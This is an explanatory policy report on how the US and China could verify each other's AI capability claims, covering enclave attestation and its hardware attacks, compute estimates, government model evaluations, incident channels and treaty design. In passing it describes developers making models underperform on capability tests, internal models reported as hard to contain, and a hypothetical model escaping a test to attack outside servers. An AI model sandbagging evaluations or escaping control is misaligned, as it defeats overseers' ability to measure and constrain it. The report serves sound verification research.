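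False alarms would also cause trouble, because a hash can fail to match through a software bug or a stray cosmic ray as well as through cheating. If inspectors checked a million jobs a day and one in a million failed by accident, they would see about one unexplained failure a day. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq as a warning and wants both governments to agree beforehand on how to investigate such failures.

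### Ways around the protection

Chip makers designed enclaves mainly to keep out other software, including software the machine's owner controls, but a state that owns the building can attack the hardware directly. Gloria Z considers it relatively easy for a state to extract secret keys by attaching a device to the link between a processor and its memory. With the right key, the state could sign an attestation for software it never ran. Cankaya's design therefore needs guards, cameras and inspections as well as taps.

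A state might be able to forge reports without touching a chip, because anyone who controls the keys that a manufacturer uses to certify its chips can do so. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, so China would have to trust that the US government could not obtain their keys. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns that users with highly sensitive data must consider whether they can trust the whole supply chain.

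Secrets can also leak through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its timing or power use. An attack called PlunderVolt lowers a processor's voltage to cause errors that expose its cryptographic keys. Manufacturers can fix individual flaws, but researchers keep finding new ones. Some measurements that would help inspectors work out what a chip is doing would also help someone steal secrets from it.

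Zero-knowledge proofs avoid most of these attacks, since a proof is valid no matter which computer produced it. But if a developer's software fails to complete a proof whenever the converted model and the real one disagree, each failure reveals a little about the numbers inside the model. Song shows that someone could exploit these failures after enough requests.

None of the methods can rule out a second model somewhere else. An owner can run an approved model in one enclave and a forbidden one in another on the same machine, and neither model's attestation would reveal the other model. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit on training in one proposed treaty. The owner could also keep the forbidden model in an undeclared building. The possibility of a hidden model matters a great deal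 when a state claims that none of its models has a certain ability, but not when it claims that at least one does.

The result of a test may reveal secrets. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 contains less than 7 bits of information, so a thousand scores would fit into a kilobyte. The weights of FlashProve's largest model take up about 200 gigabytes, so nobody could smuggle them out in the scores. Transcripts and measurements from inside the model can carry much more information than scores. But for a military, the score itself may be the most sensitive fact.

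### Honest results from weak tests

Baker and colleagues note that even a securely verified score on a risk test doesn't settle whether the model is safe enough, because somebody still has to show that the test measures the danger. Verification therefore adds less when the test is weak. In the earlier example, a clean result on a test that catches 80% of liars lowers a 50% suspicion to 17%. If a quarter of the liars it would catch can escape by swapping in a safer model, a clean result lowers the suspicion only to 29%, and proof that the developer didn't swap models lowers it to 17%. If the test would catch only 20% of liars, the same proof lowers the suspicion from 46% to 44%.

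Secrecy can also weaken a test, because good elicitation depends on finding out why the model failed. If only a score leaves the enclave, the assessor can't tell whether the model cheated, or whether it failed because it lacked the ability, refused to answer or was stopped by a fault in the test software. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff could decrypt the model's answers and judge them by hand, which avoids much of this problem but lets more information out. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its model can't do something should therefore allow repeated attempts with different prompts and tools, but each attempt gives the assessor another chance to learn something the developer wanted to hide.

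## Estimating a rival's capabilities from outside

A government that can't agree with its rival on a test can still gather evidence without the rival's permission. It can count the rival's chips, test its released models, and listen to people who know about its unreleased ones. This evidence seldom proves a capability claim, but it makes some false declarations too risky to attempt.

### From electricity to computing power

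Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, sales records show roughly how many chips a country has bought, and the electricity supply limits how many can run at once. An H100, a common AI chip from NVIDIA, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second and needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A 100-megawatt data centre could therefore run about 70,000 of them. If training achieves 40% of the chips' top speed, the whole site performs

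70,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 2.8 × 10^19 operations per second

and reaches 10^26 operations, the threshold in several AI laws, in about 41 days.

This is only an upper limit, since the owner may have used the chips to answer customers' questions during those weeks. The limit is still useful because it can support a "cannot" claim. A failed test covers one set-up, whereas a state with too few chips to train a frontier model can't have trained one, whatever prompts or tools it uses. It could still have stolen or downloaded one.

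Analysts also estimate the computation behind a particular model, usually with the formula

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training data.

Developers rarely publish how many weights a model uses per token or how many training tokens they used per weight, so outsiders have to guess. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov describes working backwards from the profit Anthropic seemed to make on its Opus 4 models. He had assumed 650 billion weights per token and 120 training tokens per weight, which gives about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now assumes 450 billion and 60, which gives about 7 × 10^25. Both sets of assumptions look reasonable from outside, but the resulting estimates fall on opposite sides of 10^26.

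### Better algorithms

Nesov changed his guesses because Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that public estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Nesov points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

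Outsiders can't check the claim, and it flatters Anthropic by making the company look efficient. But the direction is plausible. Suppose that algorithms improve sixfold a year, so that a developer needs a sixth of the computation each year to reach the same ability:

| | Operations needed | Data centre that could do it in 41 days |
|---|---|---|
| **At first** | 10^26 | 100 megawatts |
| **One year later** | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17 megawatts |
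| **Two years later** | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 megawatts |

The last of these would hold about 2,000 chips, few enough to hide in an ordinary warehouse. The same satellite picture that ruled out a certain ability in the first year would no longer rule it out in the third.

The compute needed to reach a given capability may fall more slowly for small projects. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique cuts the compute needed by only about a tenth at 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A rate that developers measure on their largest runs would therefore overstate how quickly a small data centre catches up.

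An outsider can't easily watch the research that produces these improvements either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the techniques behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those techniques took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But researchers need larger experiments to learn which ideas still work at scale, and those experiments are easier to spot.

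Much recent progress has also come from reinforcement learning, which developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained heavily with reinforcement learning. An analyst who had extrapolated from the size of earlier training runs would have missed the acceleration.

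OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that developers track pretraining loss instead, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, gives Kaplan's counterexamples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have blocked it while allowing the more capable o3.

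Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss. But it could look weak on the combined index only by selling a worse product or lying about the scores. A poor loss is bad evidence for a "cannot" claim because a developer with a strong model can produce one almost as easily as a developer with a weak model.

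### Laws that start at 10^26

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 counts the original training run plus reinforcement learning and other later training. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its compute figure also includes this later training, so most of the Claude models it released in 2026 appear to fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model.

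California's law covers any developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic has probably done so. But the law requires a release report only for models above that threshold, so Anthropic's system cards for its smaller models would be voluntary. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding the threshold in a single run, in which case it would have no obligations under the law.

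Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the company has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently. The European Union's strictest duties on general-purpose models already start at 10^25. If progress is sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of it, and California would then need to cut the threshold again.

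McCandlish also blames the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face hack outside regulation, although SB 53's narrow definition of an incident would probably have excluded it anyway. He wants regulators to consider what models can do as well as how much computation was used to train them. That would track the danger better, but a developer can make its model underperform on a capability test. Computation has the advantage that a developer knows how much it plans to use before training starts, and using it leaves records. Having a low computing threshold trigger compulsory capability tests seems better than relying on either measure alone.

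### Testing a rival's models

Anyone can test a model that a rival has released. CAISI, the American government's testing body, has tested Chinese models since 2025. In its first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

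CAISI later began to express the gap in months, by finding the earlier American model that a Chinese model matches. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers the test of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It therefore lagged by about six months overall and four months in hacking.

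In a hacking test that CAISI and AISI ran jointly in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. As of early December, the latest item about a Chinese model on a list from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

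Private estimates of the gap can be much smaller than the eight months CAISI found for DeepSeek V4. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days and ranks among the strongest open-weight models on the Progress Index. On the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the model trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points. Some of the difference between the estimates may be real progress, since DeepSeek V4 was an older model from another company, and some comes from the choice of tests.

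Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size, unlike a thermometer, so nobody can say whether a 12-point gap is large. Counting months avoids part of this problem because it needs only matching scores and release dates. But it measures the lag between releases, which can differ from the lag between the dates when the developers reached the same ability. If the American developer had held its model back for four months and the Chinese developer for one, an eight-month lag between releases would mean that the Chinese developer reached that ability 11 months later (8 − 1 + 4).

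CAISI is not a neutral judge. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head, Howard Lutnick, used the first DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That evaluation also covered censorship and adoption, which matter to American policy but are poor measures of a model's capability. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the centre and that three of its senior staff would move to the White House. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its results can also be hard to reproduce. Shen notes that CAISI did not name the American models it compared with K3, so outsiders can rerun only K3's half of the test.

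Some of CAISI's findings are more credible because they favor Chinese models, even though CAISI is an American agency. It found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. It also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI's political interests are also mixed, because a wide American lead supports boasts about American leadership, while a narrow one supports tighter controls on chip exports. If the Chinese government distrusted the figures, it could publish its own tests of the same models.

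### What open weights reveal

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, which gives a rival better evidence than any declaration could. Once a foreign government has downloaded the weights, it can test the model on questions the developer never sees, remove the safeguards, train the model further and repeat a failed attack as often as its computing resources allow. It also knows that the model can't change between tests. None of this requires the developer to cooperate or be honest, so open weights are good evidence for a claim that a model can do something and the best available basis for testing a claim that it cannot.

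Downloadable weights reveal less about how the developer made the model. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3*, a page for people who want to run the model, lists the size of the training data as undisclosed. A rival can download K3 and count its weights, but without the number of training tokens it can't calculate how much computation the training took.

Open weights do not directly show what a developer's unreleased models can do. A company might publish its second-best model to win customers while its government uses the best one. But each release should raise outsiders' minimum estimate of what the developer can build. If a state claimed that its companies could not build a model that could attack a corporate network, anyone with the K3 weights could refute the claim, since K3 completed AISI's simulated attack once in ten attempts.

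### Models that stay inside

The best recent figures on unreleased models come from a developer. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Ten days later Kaplan published scores for three of Anthropic's internal models. 机器之心 gives these figures on the combined index:

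| 2026 | Internal model | Compared with Fable 5.2 (179.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **August** | 175.8 | 3.6 lower |
| **September** | 181.8 | 2.4 higher |
| **November** | 186.3 | 6.9 higher |

Fable 5.2 was the strongest model Anthropic had released when Kaplan wrote. The November model's lead over it is larger than the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 (4.7 points) or from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 (4.8 points). This comparison assumes that a point means the same at every level, which Lewis would doubt. The result supports Axios's claim that Anthropic was ahead of its own products, though the lead is perhaps smaller than "far more powerful" suggests. The figures don't show whether the November model was hard to control.

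OpenAI's unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had no index score for the unreleased model, so a rival couldn't tell from these disclosures which company was ahead. Even the scores for released models are hard to compare, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public set-up.

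A rival would also like to know how much a company's models speed up its research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the company. *My picture of the present in AI*, which appeared before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, gave an outside guess of around 1.6 times for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic. METR, which had confidential access, later gave a range for a related measure at Anthropic that was wide enough to include that guess, so the access narrowed the uncertainty less than one might expect.

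### People who talk

People who left or opposed a secret programme have sometimes exposed it. Defectors, for example, revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in Iran, where an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002. International inspectors then visited and found that Iran had broken its obligations. The group had a strong motive to exaggerate, but it had given inspectors something specific to check.

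Leaks about AI are harder to follow up than leaks about nuclear programs. An inspector can visit a secret enrichment plant, but a report that a company has a powerful model leads only to servers that look like any others. Intelligence agencies can look for indirect signs, and Scher suggests watching for chip rentals and hiring. Another sign is a halt in publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. A similar halt would be weaker evidence in AI, because competition already gives companies a reason to keep their methods secret.

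Scher proposes paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects because of their reports, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Rewards would also attract people who invent stories, like the informant who described Iraq's mobile laboratories, so a government would need a way to check each report before acting on it.

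Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier research, but only a few may know about a given secret model, and AI systems may soon do most of the work. If five people know and each has a 2% chance of speaking up in a year, the chance that at least one of them will is only about 10%.

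## Exchanges and agreements between states

Governments can learn about a rival's AI systems by talking to the rival, if it is willing, instead of relying on leaks and satellite pictures. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, agreed in September 2026 to discuss AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The agreement commits them to very little. Researchers have proposed that states go further, from exchanging test results to inspecting each other's data centres.

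### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The US and China held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, which produced no joint statement. They resumed talks in 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held the first of these sessions in September. Days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue.

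ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical American and Chinese announcements. The two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, meet again in November and establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The American version uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

This wording obliges each side to meet the other and set up the channel, but not to report anything in particular. It doesn't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or mention what models can do. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the two sides had not settled who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements did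 not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By contrast, in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war.

An incident in spring 2026 shows why the definition matters. Huxiu recounts a CNN report that American military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and that the chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. China would surely have wanted to know about the error, but reporting it would have shown China how American forces use AI. Huxiu links the incident to the new channel, but neither government has.

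An alert would be fairly good evidence of a capability. If Washington warned Beijing that an American model had escaped from a test and attacked outside servers, Beijing could probably believe that the model was able to do it, since governments seldom invent incidents that embarrass them. If no alerts came, Beijing would learn almost nothing, because the American government might have had no incidents, kept them to itself or never heard about them. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the plan. A government can report only the incidents it knows about, and California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack.

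Lim and Kok also quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who thinks the channel could work without much trust because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. He recommends named contacts, a common way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures to help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Earlier hotlines have not always worked. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

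On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge about nuclear weapons in 2024. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new pledge will work. Outsiders could hardly check it, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds would also count as involved.

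Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate AI round in November. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Measures that need little access

The incident channel is a confidence-building measure, which researchers had been suggesting for AI for several years. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which deals with military systems, takes as one model the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for ships that met at sea. It suggests similar rules for autonomous ships and aircraft, markings to identify them, areas they stay out of, and more openness about how armed forces test them. Other navies could observe much of this without entering a base, and states could start at once. But these measures concern how a system behaves, and a drone that keeps its distance in peacetime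 may be able to do much more in a war.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker et al., 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held on general-purpose models. It lists six measures: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, labels that show where content came from, joint exercises in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and shared datasets and tests. Companies already use most of these domestically. The joint exercises and shared tests are the most useful for capability claims because foreign experts could see a model succeed for themselves. However, they would see only the model the host chose to show them, just as visitors to the Lugar Center in Georgia saw only the building they had come to see.

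Brundage's case for signalling that AI development is benign is more ambitious because it concerns purpose. A state might want to show that it isn't preparing an attack or secretly training a model for its armed forces. Capability tests can't show this, so rivals would need evidence of what the state's computers are doing and what its staff know. Governments could start rewarding whistleblowers now, but collecting detailed evidence about computing would require the equipment described in the more intrusive proposals.

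### Oversight, proofs and infrastructure

Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. The study starts from the idea that governments must turn general goals into concrete claims before anyone can check them. For example, "our models are safe" is too vague to check, but "this model scored below 50% on this test" can be checked. The study discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

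Oversight relies on human assessors, such as the METR staff who work inside Anthropic. With documents, interviews and access to the model, they can check claims about how a company tested a model and who uses it. Companies already allow this, but only for assessors they trust, and an American company is unlikely to admit a team from Beijing. The American and Chinese governments might each admit the other's assessors to a few sites or agree on assessors from a third country.

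Zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to claims about a particular set of weights, such as its test score. A government could check another state's proof on its own computers without seeing the weights. These proofs are still slow, but running tests inside protected hardware instead requires both states to trust the chips.

Infrastructure here means chips, cables and data centres, which can provide evidence of which computations a site ran. Inspectors would need physical access to install and protect their equipment, and nobody has built a complete system. Shih and colleagues write that some mechanisms are more developed than others, and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and work with public authorities and companies. The study shows that researchers from both countries can agree on what to investigate, though it is not a negotiating position.

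### Inspecting data centres

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, proposes that two states each install simple, single-purpose verification devices in their data centres. They would also set up a data centre that both had verified, where they could run computations without revealing private data. This would let them check that a declared data centre had done only the work its owner declared. Cankaya's design, with its network taps and sealed computers, uses the same basic idea. The report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons, so the scheme would leave out many military uses of AI.

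Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, acknowledges that many ideal technical solutions aren't ready, but argues that giving inspectors more access can often replace them. If chips can't yet report what they are doing, inspectors could live at the data centre and monitor them. This would make verification possible sooner but expose more secrets, so it would suit only governments that worried more about AI than about spying by each other.

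A treaty that MIRI researchers drafted in 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. States would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to a monitored site. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so the largest cluster allowed outside these sites would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit. A hundred such clusters could reach it in 18 days if they worked together efficiently, but they would be much harder to hide.

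*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods for detecting unauthorised AI training and unauthorised data centres. It compares how much access each method requires and lists ways to evade it.

### Two states and a hacking test

Suppose two states each declare that none of their models scores above 50% on an agreed hacking test. To make the declaration checkable, they first have to specify the harness, budget and number of attempts. An assessor can then check the claim for any model it can test, though a model that passes might still do better with another harness. Nobody can verify the broader claim that no prompt or tool could ever bring a model above 50%.

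The test also needs enough tasks that a model over the limit is unlikely to pass by chance. If the limit is 50%, a model that would solve 55% of such tasks in the long run has about a 28% chance of scoring 50% or less on 50 independent tasks, and about a 9% chance on 200. The states could reduce this risk by setting the passing score a few points below the limit.

Choosing the limit is also difficult. If anyone has published the weights of a model that scores 60%, both states can download it and exceed any lower limit without training anything. The states would have to set the limit above the score of the best open model and raise it whenever somebody released a better one.

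| Mechanism | What it could confirm | How an undeclared model escapes |
|---|---|---|
| **Declarations and an incident channel** | Nothing directly, though a later hack could contradict a declaration | Nobody looks for it |
| **A shared test that each state runs itself** | What each state says its models scored | The state omits it from the results |
| **Visiting assessors** | That the declared models stay below the limit even when experts try to raise their scores | The state keeps it at another site, though staff might talk |
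| **Protected tests or zero-knowledge proofs** | That particular weights received a particular score | The state never submits its weights |
| **Monitoring of declared data centres** | That these sites run only the models that passed | It runs in an undeclared building |
| **Satellite pictures and chip records** | Roughly how much computing power is unaccounted for | It uses too few chips to notice |

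The first four mechanisms in the table cover only declared models, so they provide almost no evidence about hidden ones. A state that is hiding its best model can submit the others and pass as easily as an honest state. If each state initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is hiding a model above the limit, it should still think so after every declared model passes.

Monitoring would help if a hidden model had to run on declared chips. If monitoring gave each state a 50% chance of catching such a model, a clean result would reduce that state's suspicion from 30% to about 18%. If the model could run elsewhere and the chance of catching it were only 10%, suspicion would fall to about 28%.

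Once trained, a model can easily run elsewhere. Eight GPUs were enough to run GLM-5.1. If each used as much power as an H100, together they would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger. A state would need many more chips to attack thousands of networks at once, but not to keep the model in reserve.

Training is easier to notice, but a state could do most of it openly. It could train two versions of a model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, then declare the weaker one and hide the stronger one. Inspectors who monitored all of the training might find both versions, but those who arrived afterwards would have to rely on records or whistleblowers.

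Verification could therefore give each state good evidence that the models it knows about are below the limit, and some evidence that the other state isn't using a stronger model on a large scale. It couldn't rule out that a stronger model exists. The agreement might still be useful if both states mainly feared large-scale attacks, but not if one copy of a strong model could do unacceptable damage.

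### What to limit, and who gains

The Oxford proposal is hopeful about what states could verify by adding equipment to data centres. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* makes a similar case and says that verification technology made nuclear agreements possible. It reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. But the nuclear comparison is less encouraging for limits on capability, because inspectors can weigh fissile material but can't measure everything a model might do.

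That difficulty is a reason to limit computing power instead. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the United Nations, describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, since frontier AI needs it and governments can control the movement or design of the hardware. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach. It also restricts research, because the limits become less effective as algorithms improve, but small experiments are very hard to detect. A computing limit is easier to check than the hacking test but measures the danger less directly. A combined agreement could require states to declare large training runs and then test the resulting models, though it would still miss small runs that nobody declared.

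Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development on the grounds that this would help China catch up. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. According to Lim and Kok, Beijing objects to measures that could restrict its own ability to catch up.

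Both objections have some basis. Suppose one state's best model scores 70% on the hacking test and the other's scores 55%. A limit of 60% would force the leader to give up its best model while letting the other improve. A limit of 80% would affect neither for now but would later stop the leader first. A cap on chips might instead favor the leader by preserving an advantage it had already gained from better algorithms. Neither state can easily tell whether the other proposes a limit out of fear of AI or to gain an advantage, because either motive could lead it to choose the same limit.

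Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks partly for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This intelligence may help persuade sceptics in Washington that the talks are worthwhile, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the two countries can also use the talks to gain time for research on controlling AI.

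A state's decision to join may depend mostly on what it expects from a lead. An essay in War on the Rocks examines a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. Both would plausibly want this if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy was worth. Let *m* be the chance that a secret lead becomes permanent, *V* the value of that to the state, and *K* what it would lose if its secrecy set off a crash race instead. Concealment pays if

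*mV* > (1 − *m*)*K*.

With *K* at 10 and *V* at 20, the state would conceal its training only if it thought the chance of a monopoly was above 33%. With *V* at 100, that threshold falls to 9%. Better verification can raise the risk of getting caught, but a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power permanently may accept a very high risk.

### The Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent

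People can use the Convention to support opposite conclusions about AI. Those who want inspections can cite the Soviet Union, which ran a huge weapons programme despite signing a ban that had no inspections. Wasil and colleagues include biosecurity in their case studies of dual-use agreements, and stress the need for robust verification and for ways to adapt to rapid technical change. Those who prefer to start with voluntary measures can cite the yearly declarations, which have survived for four decades and could still become a basis for inspections. Opponents of verification can argue, as the United States did in 2001, that inspections would expose secrets and still miss cheats.

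The AI incident channel closely resembles form B of the Biological Weapons Convention's declarations, on which states report unusual outbreaks of disease. An honest report about the anthrax in Sverdlovsk would have exposed a banned programme, so the Soviet government had a strong reason to blame infected meat. No treaty bans powerful AI models, so a government can report an accident with one without admitting a violation. This should make honest reporting easier, unless the report would reveal a secret military system. A future ban on certain models could make governments less willing to report accidents.

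AI is easier to check than biology in some respects. Outsiders can spot a large training run more easily than a few fermenters, and an agreed test score is more precise than the Biological Weapons Convention's distinction between peaceful and hostile purposes. These advantages shrink once training is finished, because a state can hide a copy of a model as easily as a vial of bacteria and can start using it much sooner.

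The politics of AI are harder than those of biological weapons in at least one way. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Convention existed, because it saw limited military value in them. Neither Washington nor Beijing sees AI that way. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened chip controls earlier the same week.

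The visits that the United States, Britain and Russia arranged in 1992 may be a closer comparison than the Convention as a whole, because they involved a few powerful states that wanted equal access to one another's sites. The visits broke down over military laboratories, and an AI agreement could fail in the same way. American and Chinese companies might eventually accept foreign monitoring of their commercial data centres, especially if customers also wanted proof of what ran there. The two countries' armed forces would probably refuse, and a military data centre is one of the most likely places to keep an undeclared model.
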